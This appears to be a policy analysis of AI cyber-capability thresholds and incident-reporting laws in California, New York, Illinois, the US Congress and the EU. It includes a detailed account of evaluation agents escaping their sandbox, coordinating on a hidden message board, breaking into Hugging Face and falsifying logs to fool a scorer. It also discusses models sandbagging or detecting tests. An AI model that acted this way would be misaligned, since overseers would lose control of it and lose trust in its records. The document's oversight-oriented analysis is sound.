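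AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also describes the test conditions. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, whereas a large company would normally have staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the jump between models is real, but a well-staffed company might have stopped some of these attacks.

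### How well the evidence fits the Critical rating

AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The results best match the condition about complete attacks on hardened targets, because the models found their own way through Zero Energy, a hardened network, without human help. The main doubt is whether a network without active defenders counts as hardened, which OpenAI's definition leaves unclear.

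The condition about zero-day exploits requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI's published evidence consists mainly of one browser, one browser engine and one operating system, a narrow sample even though all three are extremely widely used. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found mixed results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. In tests of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

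OpenAI was probably right to apply the rating, because meeting either condition is enough and wrongly withholding it would have been more dangerous than wrongly applying it. But a company keen to avoid the label could have cited the Elite results to argue that Astra fell short. Words like "many" and "hardened" are vague enough to support both readings, and no regulator has defined them.

Zero Energy will also be of little use for measuring further progress by OpenAI's models, since after 12 out of 12 they can improve only in speed and cost. The same is true of ExploitBench at 100%. Each new threshold needs a new test, and building Zero Energy took longer than the interval between some model releases.

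### How the law uses private thresholds

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set any thresholds itself, and California has no power to reject one as too high. The developer must follow what it has published until it changes it, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

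The EU code goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it requires signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide decisions. For cyber offence, a signatory must define risk tiers based on capability and state when it would accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU, shows how a company turns these rules into practice. It has three cyber tiers:

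- At Tier 1, the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical assistance with known methods of attack.
- At Tier 2, it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, e.g., by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets.
- Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold.

OpenAI may go ahead with a model if the remaining risk is acceptable after accounting for its safeguards and a safety margin. The company must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold.

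The EU code calls for at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that the developer has a next limit to watch for. Astra, as a Critical model, has presumably reached Tier 3, the framework's highest. To follow the code, OpenAI would have to describe a level of cyber capability above any in its current policy.

California may also be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise to safeguard a Critical model during development. The promise is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. That document covers released models and only "in some cases" internal ones, in connection with risks from a model circumventing oversight. Failing to protect an unreleased Critical model might therefore break OpenAI's own policy without clearly breaking the framework that the state can enforce. Anthropic raises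 a similar issue by separating its voluntary policy from its compliance framework.

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to identify their own thresholds but add minimum requirements by regulation. Officials could in principle use these requirements to define terms such as "hardened", or to stop a company from omitting cyber capability from its thresholds. Their effectiveness would depend largely on whether officials could revise them as fast as the models improve.

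### Whether a developer must report crossing a threshold

None of the US state laws treats reaching a threshold as a reportable incident in itself. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September were voluntary. The company's governance framework provides for reports to authorities after incidents, but not when a model reaches a new tier.

The nearest equivalent is the regular summary of the risks from internal model use, which SB 53 requires from large developers and the FRONTIER Act would require federally. Under SB 53, the summary is due every three months unless the developer has given the Office of Emergency Services another reasonable schedule.

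Quarterly summaries can leave the state unaware of a dangerous capability for almost three months. Suppose a developer sends its summary on 30 June and discovers on 10 July that an internal model can take over a hardened network. If the developer keeps to its schedule, the state may not find out until 30 September, 82 days later. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time for such an attack was under 16 hours. If the model did serious damage in the meantime, the incident duty could apply, but the warning would come too late to help the victim.

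In the EU, developers inform the AI Office of a new tier through the model report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's framework provides for a review every six months and for an update if the grounds for that judgment have materially weakened, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities. But OpenAI need not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The model report gives officials a fuller explanation than an incident report would, but it mainly covers models that the developer is placing on the market.

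Representative Nathaniel Moran wants his June 2026 bill to speed up the government's response to failures. A report of a dangerous capability could be more useful for that purpose than an incident report, because it could arrive before the failure. Authorities could then warn operators of vulnerable systems, arrange their own tests or ask how the developer was containing the model.

There are two objections to making developers report when a model crosses a capability threshold. Models improve gradually rather than in a single event, so it may be unclear on which day the duty began, and a detailed report would tell anyone who stole it what the model could attack. Both problems are manageable if the duty covers only a developer's highest tiers, starts when the developer formally finds that a model has reached one of them or can no longer rule that out, and requires only a short notice. OpenAI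 has announced its Critical cyber rating for only two models, so an authority would not receive too many notices to handle.

### When developers move their thresholds

A reporting duty tied to thresholds that companies set for themselves can change whenever a company revises them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced much of this with public goals and industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

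Anthropic's defence is that one careful company cannot make the world safe by pausing, because less careful rivals would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit, but it supports thresholds that bind every developer, which only governments can impose. Anthropic largely agrees, and in June 2026 it called for frontier developers to test for a set of catastrophic risks that includes offensive cyber operations, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act on them (Anthropic, 2026).

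Some changes to a threshold improve it rather than weaken it. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better. A law that prohibited changes to thresholds would also prevent such corrections. But Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, so an official comparing two of its reports may have to check whether the model or the definition changed. Publishing each change with reasons, as SB 53 requires for compliance frameworks, helps officials see this problem but does not solve it.

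OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence to the contrary. The company applied its highest threshold to its own product and accepted a delay of several weeks. But it did so in the weeks after a public breach, and a developer under less scrutiny might not do the same.

### When testing less means reporting less

SB 53's summaries cover any assessment the developer has made, so a company that tests its internal models more thoroughly has more to report and may have to tell the state about an alarming result. This gives a company that wants to avoid such reports a reason to leave its hardest tests until just before release.

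This can happen without bad intentions. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged the resulting risk low. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The explanation is reasonable, but the change shows how easily a company can loosen a testing rule it wrote itself.

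Minimum assessment standards are the most direct remedy. They could require developers to test every frontier model before extensive internal use, with safeguards off, good tools and a realistic budget, on at least one complete simulated attack. The budget matters because a tester who stopped every Zero Energy run after ten hours would have missed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes. However, companies may do only what the standards list, so officials would have to update them often.

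Another remedy is to treat a model as crossing a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has done this, and it treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that tests less then finds it harder to show that its model is below the threshold. A regulation that made this approach compulsory would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing, but for now it is a company practice that OpenAI can change.

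### When a model suspects a test

Test results are also harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In OpenAI's governance framework, one example of the lowest tier for loss of control is a model that can subtly underperform when instructed to.

This matters much more when a model fails than when it succeeds. Breaking into a hardened network proves the capability, whatever the model inferred about the network, so the Zero Energy successes are solid evidence. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill or that it held back, so a failure that a developer uses to show that a model is below a threshold deserves more suspicion.

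Tests of a model's behaviour are even less reliable. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The score alone is not enough to tell whether Astra's training worked or Astra was better at detecting decoys. Records of what a model does in ordinary internal work are a useful check, because that work contains fewer signs of a test.

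Reports on a fixed schedule help with several of these problems because the developer has to send one whether or not it believes a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. The company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and doing so required more subjective judgment than it liked. So it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, regardless of what the threshold assessment found.

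However, the reporting schedule has to keep up with the technology. AISI measures progress by how long the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably would take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, and that later models were ahead of even the faster trend. At the 4.7-month rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. A six-monthly report could therefore be badly out of date before the next one arrives, which is a good reason to combine scheduled reports with a prompt notice when a model reaches the top tier.

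## Which events must be reported: the legal definitions compared

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical words to define the events that a developer must report. The FRONTIER Act bill and the EU rules cover more events. The difference is greatest for cyber incidents, because many of them injure nobody.

### California's four kinds of event

In SB 53, the California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

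- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

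The clause on weights covers theft, because exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system. It also covers an intruder who only gains access to the weights, or who alters them to change how the model behaves. In each case, the clause applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. One minor injury would be enough, but if nobody was hurt, even the theft of a model that cost a billion dollars to train would not be covered.

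Harm from a catastrophic risk can include property damage, but the conditions are much stricter. The incident must meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or extortion. A cyberattack that people direct with a model's help therefore does not qualify, however much damage it does.

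The law includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the billion dollars, but a fall in a victim's share price could not. It also leaves out risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, which could exclude help with a well-known attack method.

It is not entirely clear how much harm must occur. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a payment network and could foreseeably cause $3 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $200 million. On a strict reading, a risk of billion-dollar damage has not materialised. But the clause refers only to "harm", without a figure, so a regulator could argue that $200 million in losses from such an attack is enough. The strict reading seems more natural, and a company's lawyers would presumably adopt it.

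SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the phrase must at least cover a model that its developer can no longer direct or stop. Here too, the incident must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable.

The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer. Lying to a customer or tricking another company's server is not enough. The exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a developer probably could not rely on it if a model hid its actions from monitoring staff during a test of its hacking skills. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how.

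### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois definitions closely track those of New York and California. New York's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly list the same four events with the same injury conditions, and their definitions of catastrophic risk also match California's. Most of the analysis of whether an event qualifies in one of these states therefore applies in the other two.

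The texts differ on what the developer must know before the duty to report begins. In California, the duty begins when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, it begins when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York applies that test as well as one based on the developer's own determination. A developer would therefore find it harder in New York or Illinois than in California to justify a delay by saying its inquiry was unfinished.

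New York's original definition was much wider. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a "safety incident" included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Under this definition, a developer might have had to report stolen weights as soon as it discovered the theft. The 2026 amendment repealed the definition, which made New York's law more consistent with California's but meant that the state would no longer receive such early warnings.

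### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The July text of the U.S. House bill copies most of California's definition but deletes the words about death and bodily injury, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would be reportable. The deception clause is almost unchanged.

The bill also changes the definition of catastrophic risk. The states' definitions list expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bill adds cyber weapons and refers to help "that is not publicly available". Adding cyber weapons brings in some attacks directed by people, because the condition about human oversight does not apply to help with weapons. However, the bill does not define a cyber weapon, and the harm would still have to be catastrophic.

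Deleting the injury condition creates other problems. An engineer who opened a file of model weights a day after her permission lapsed would technically have gained unauthorised access, even if she meant no harm and copied nothing. Loss of control is even harder to interpret, because it could mean a model that nobody can shut down or an agent that ignored one instruction and deleted the wrong folder. The bill's rulemaking section requires regulations on what counts as a substantial modification of a model, but not on what counts as loss of control.

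### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

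The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold. It can also cover incidents in which the model acted under close human direction. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not define "incident" and creates no duty to report incidents that are not serious.

The definition refers to AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, but Article 55 places duties on the providers of models. One model may be built into thousands of products that its developer has never seen. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers to track and document incidents, but it does not specify how closely the model must be connected to the harm.

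The Code of Practice bases reporting on the model's involvement in the harm. According to act legal, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough, so a signatory should not wait for proof. Commitment 9, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), also covers "the entire model lifecycle", so an incident during development can count even if the company has not released the model.

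For cyber risk, the most important addition in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a separate category of serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights. A breach can fall into this category even if nobody is injured. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of a model's weights or associated assets from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

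It is unclear whether the Code can widen the legal duty in this way. The same glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A provider could argue that a theft of weights is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four outcomes listed there. The obvious reply is that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property, which is one of those outcomes.

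The Commission has not resolved this point. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems refers to the purchase price for property damage. The weights of an unreleased model have no purchase price. The uncertainty matters most for companies such as Meta that have not signed the Code, since signatories have already accepted the wider list.

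### Four cyber events under each definition

These hypothetical events show how the definitions apply. In each case, the model is large enough for every law to cover it, and its developer offers it in the EU.

- **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies a frontier model's weights from the developer's servers. The developer notices the next day but finds no sign that anyone has used the copy.
- **A disabled hospital.** A criminal group uses ordinary accounts to have a model find flaws in a hospital's software and write code to exploit them. Members of the group choose the target and approve each step. The hospital loses its computers for four days, six patients become seriously ill because of delayed treatment, and the damage comes to $30 million.
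- **An unrequested break-in.** A customer asks a model to collect delivery records from a supplier. The supplier's server refuses access, so the model finds a flaw in it, gets in and takes the records.
- **A bypass caught early.** A user poses as a security tester and persuades a model to write an exploit that its safeguards should have blocked. The developer's staff notice and close the account before the user can attack anyone.

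| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act alone | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No: no death or injury | Yes: exfiltration is enough | Unclear: is it serious harm to property? | Yes: exfiltration is on the Code's list |
| Disabled hospital | No: people directed the attack | No: the harm is too small | Probably yes: serious harm to health | Yes: serious harm to health, and a cyberattack |
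| Unrequested break-in | No: no injury or catastrophic harm | Unclear: is it loss of control? | Probably no: no serious harm | Unclear: is the breach serious? |
| Bypass caught early | No: no harm, and the model did not deceive its developer | No: same reasons | No: no harm | No: a near miss |

None of the four events would be reportable in the three states, not even the one at the hospital, where people became seriously ill. The group used the model through ordinary accounts, so nobody gained access to its weights. Nobody lost control of the model in the usual sense, because it did what its users told it to. The remaining ground for reporting, harm from a catastrophic risk, does not apply because people oversaw the attack.

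A higher death toll would not make the attack reportable under the state laws. Under California's definition, the developer would have no duty to report even if 60 patients had died, provided the group's oversight of the model was meaningful. Under the FRONTIER Act, 60 deaths probably would make the attack reportable, as long as the code counted as a cyber weapon and the model's help was not publicly available. If the model had carried out the whole attack unattended, 60 deaths would make it reportable under all the American texts.

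It is unclear when human oversight stops being meaningful. The group might type a single instruction and return two days later to find the hospital's network disabled. Choosing the target is a form of human involvement, but it is not much like supervising the attack. As models become better at working alone, more criminal attacks may fit the definition, though a developer could always argue that the criminals were in charge.

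The unrequested break-in resembles the Hugging Face breach, since a model entered another company's system without anyone asking it to. Under the federal bill, whether it must be reported depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The customer had not authorised the break-in, but could presumably have stopped the model at any time. In the EU, the duty to report could depend on what the records contained. If they included the names and addresses of private individuals, taking them might infringe data protection law, and the Act covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

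In the early bypass, a person deceived the model, and none of the American definitions covers that unless catastrophic harm or another listed event follows. If the model itself had hidden the exploit from the developer's monitors, the developer would have to judge under the deception clause whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code defines deception more broadly and includes a model that deliberately underperforms in a test, but it uses the definition to identify sources of risk, not as a trigger for reporting.

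### Conditions that only an investigation can settle

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identify a general fault in definitions that require confirmed harm. A developer can often see the dangerous event, such as a theft of weights, but the harm happens later on somebody else's systems. The victim, such as a hospital, can see the harm but probably doesn't know which model, if any, was involved. Neither has enough information to apply the definition, and one of the main purposes of a report is to combine what they know.

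Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and the developer notices within a day. In August, a gang uses the stolen copy in an attack that injures a patient, and in October investigators link the copy to the March theft. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would have no duty to report until the injury in August, and would probably not know about that duty until October. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report in March, when officials might still have been able to help trace the copy or warn likely targets.

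The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois does not solve this, because it lowers the evidence a developer needs for each condition without removing any condition. A developer may be certain that someone has stolen its weights but have no grounds to believe that the theft has injured anyone. The standard would be much more effective in the federal bill, where a reasonable belief that a theft had occurred would be enough to require a report.

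Other conditions cause similar delays:

- Whether an attack had meaningful human oversight may depend on messages and logs that only the attackers have.
- Total damage of more than $1 billion may take months to calculate.
- In the EU, nobody may know whether disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible until engineers have tried to repair it.
- Materially increased catastrophic risk is the conclusion of a risk assessment, not something staff can observe.

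The Code accepts a suspected causal link, which helps with one of these uncertainties because a developer need not prove that its model caused a death before reporting it. The developer still has to learn about the death, however. A recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* justifies keeping records before anything goes wrong on the grounds that relevant information is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it becomes aware of an incident. Such records improve the eventual report but don't make it arrive sooner.

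### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether their own framework of eight criteria would pick out the AI incidents that deserved attention. They selected and combined the criteria from 27 candidates in AI regulation, incident databases and reporting schemes from other fields. They did not apply the EU Act or SB 53 to the incidents.

An assessor applies the criteria in order, first checking whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. The assessor escalates immediately, even without confirmed harm, if AI helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if model weights were exfiltrated, or if a developer lost control of a model. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier cases with the same root cause and considers them together. The remaining criteria cover the harm's type, severity, spread across borders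 and irreversibility, as well as near misses.

The three possible results are "escalate" (the incident needs international coordination), "alert" (governments should share information or offer support) and "discard" (no international response is necessary). For each of ten documented incidents, the researchers worked out which criterion would have triggered escalation and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

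The framework classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. In one of these, a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. The campaign triggered immediate escalation, although none of the three conditions for immediate escalation obviously covers spying directed by people.

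The spying campaign also shows how much such a framework can differ from the law. Under California's definition, Anthropic probably would not have had to report the campaign, because people ran it and it caused no known deaths or injuries. The campaign fits much better under the EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks.

In another cyber case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. They did little harm, but a criminal with the same access could have done far more. The near-miss criterion produced an alert, whereas a framework based only on realised harm would have scored the incident low.

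The first discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The second was a military use of AI that fell outside the scope of the rules. The third was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, a case in which the researchers treated AI as a possible means of detection, not as a cause.

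Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing definitions, based on this exercise and their reading of the laws. One is the requirement for confirmed harm. Another is that the laws assess incidents individually, so many small harms may never add up to a reportable one. If a model working alone attacked ten hospitals and seriously injured eight patients at each, 80 people would be injured in total. But SB 53 counts casualties from "a single incident", so the developer could treat the attacks as ten incidents, none of which passed the threshold of 50. The EU Code lets signatories group similar serious incidents in one report, according to act legal, but this doesn't turn several minor incidents into a serious one.

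The researchers also criticise legal terms that a company cannot readily test, such as "serious harm" to health, which has no measurable threshold. An infringement of fundamental rights is even harder to test for, because a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation and then work out how a breach would appear in its data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to measure but so high that a cyber breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall well below them.

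The remaining weakness is in handling continuous harms with no clear beginning, such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. One proposal is to report unusual changes in the rate of harm, but this matters less for a break-in or a theft, which can usually be dated.

The study is more useful for identifying gaps than for showing how well any trigger would perform. The researchers designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions. Two of the five escalated cases, involving deepfakes and psychological harm, never reached the required severity in any single category, so their escalation depended on a judgment about the combined harm. All ten cases were already notable, and without a large sample of ordinary events, the study cannot show how many false alarms the framework would produce.

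Gomez and colleagues also incorrectly write that SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, where it helps determine which employees the chapter protects. The definition that governs developers' reports omits property damage, so their criticism applies even more strongly to the reporting duty.

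### The case for narrow wording

The best argument for making injury a condition of reporting is that it gives companies certainty. A large developer that fails to report in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so its staff need to know what the law requires. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a model was briefly out of control, but a death or injury is usually a plain fact once discovered.

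Narrow wording also prevents false alarms. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 5 million tasks a day, and once per million tasks an agent exceeds its instructions in a way that someone could call a loss of control. Without an injury condition, the developer might have to file five reports a day, or more than 1,800 a year, most of them about trivial mistakes. It might also report doubtful cases to protect itself.

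These arguments are persuasive for loss of control, at least until legislators define it. A definition could cover a model that enters systems it has no permission to use, copies itself elsewhere or resists being shut down. This would exclude most trivial mistakes from reporting without making officials wait for an injury. Whether the law should also require reports of near misses, where such attempts fail, is a separate question.

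The arguments are much weaker for stolen weights. A developer that finds an outsider has copied its model knows something serious has happened, and such thefts should be rare enough for an authority to examine each one. The injury condition makes the duty less certain, because the developer has to find out what the thief did with the copy. Legislators could exclude cases like the engineer's lapsed permission by exempting accidental access by staff when no weights leave the company.

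The human oversight condition also adds little certainty. It keeps many criminal uses of a model out of the state definitions, but in a large attack the developer must work out how closely the criminals supervised the model, which would be harder to establish than the number of people injured.

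## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach tested against each law

The Hugging Face breach is a hard case for every definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's models attacked another company without being instructed to and kept going for days, which is the sort of event that cyber risk rules are meant to catch. But nobody was physically injured, and the known losses were small.

### From the first warnings to OpenAI's disclosure

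OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult capture-the-flag tasks. To measure its models' full capabilities, it ran the test without the safeguards that stop customers from using them for high-risk cyber work (OpenAI, 2026). It intended the agents, separate running copies of the models, to work in isolation and without direct access to the internet. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

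OpenAI had its first warning in late May, when an internal team noticed that an agent in training was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet despite the restrictions, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged similar activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the people leading the response did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another. The cyber evaluations then resumed.

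By 8 July, agents were outside the test environment again. Many could not solve their tasks, and some began searching outside services for a way to pass. On 9 July, one agent broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face. Over the following days, they ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents were also breaking into parts of OpenAI's own research network until 19 July.

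Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a disclosure on 16 July. The disclosure, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

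A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its own role public on 21 July. The alert came eight days after the break-in, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach three days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

### What the published accounts left open

Hugging Face could describe the attack in its disclosure but could not identify the attacker. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. He also said OpenAI had no malicious intent.

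In its first statement, which it called preliminary, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable unreleased model and acknowledged that safeguards had been off. The statement gave no date for the start of the attack or for OpenAI's discovery of it, and did not mention the earlier warnings. A week later, the company added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

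*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the information still missing in July: how secure the test environment had been, what pressures the task had put on the models, how far these models differed from the public versions, how long detection and containment had taken, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and under what conditions it would restart testing.

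OpenAI's statement of 26 August, published with a longer technical report, answered many of these questions. It gave a timeline and admitted that the company had missed warnings. To explain the agents' persistence, OpenAI reported that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It was still reviewing why the observation in late May had not led to an earlier response.

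METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the only detailed outside account of the models' behaviour. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some joined even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

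OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR also corrected this account, concluding that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Even an honest developer may misunderstand an event in the first few days, so an authority that receives only the first report could be left with a mistaken account.

METR disclosed limits on its independence. It took no payment but accepted free computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that, while editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging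 other companies from inviting investigators.

The larger gap is that METR's scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network and the company's own investigation. As a result, almost everything known about how OpenAI handled the warnings in May comes from the company itself, though a regulator would presumably ask about this first.

### California's deception clause

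Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, because the breach injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. The only remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer.

The clause first requires that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think it is arguable whether the agents did this. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but arguably they were only using every available means to finish the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

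METR's findings make this element much easier to satisfy. Agents did extensive research into falsifying, editing or deleting the records of their own actions, and they succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI could fairly object that the clause refers to deception aimed at controls or monitoring, while the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, not the security team. But developers use the same transcripts to monitor their models, so falsifying them weakens monitoring whatever the agents' motive.

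The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena find no sign that OpenAI designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests probably does not apply.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking skill makes a model's actions more consequential, but so does almost any improvement in capability. They consider an incident with little financial damage and no injuries far from one that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

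There is a reasonable counterargument. The statute's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a well-known technology company. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow real loss of control. The clause doesn't specify a baseline. The breach may have added little compared with what experts already believed about these models, but it added a great deal compared with what anyone had seen a model do to a real company.

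Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported on 9 September that California had taken the narrower view and said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. METR's report had been public for two weeks by then. The state's conclusion is defensible because every element has to be present and the last one is so uncertain. A developer with a similar incident can now cite that conclusion as a reason not to report.

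State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, told Mission Local that the narrower law had been a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen SB 53, which the company had once opposed.

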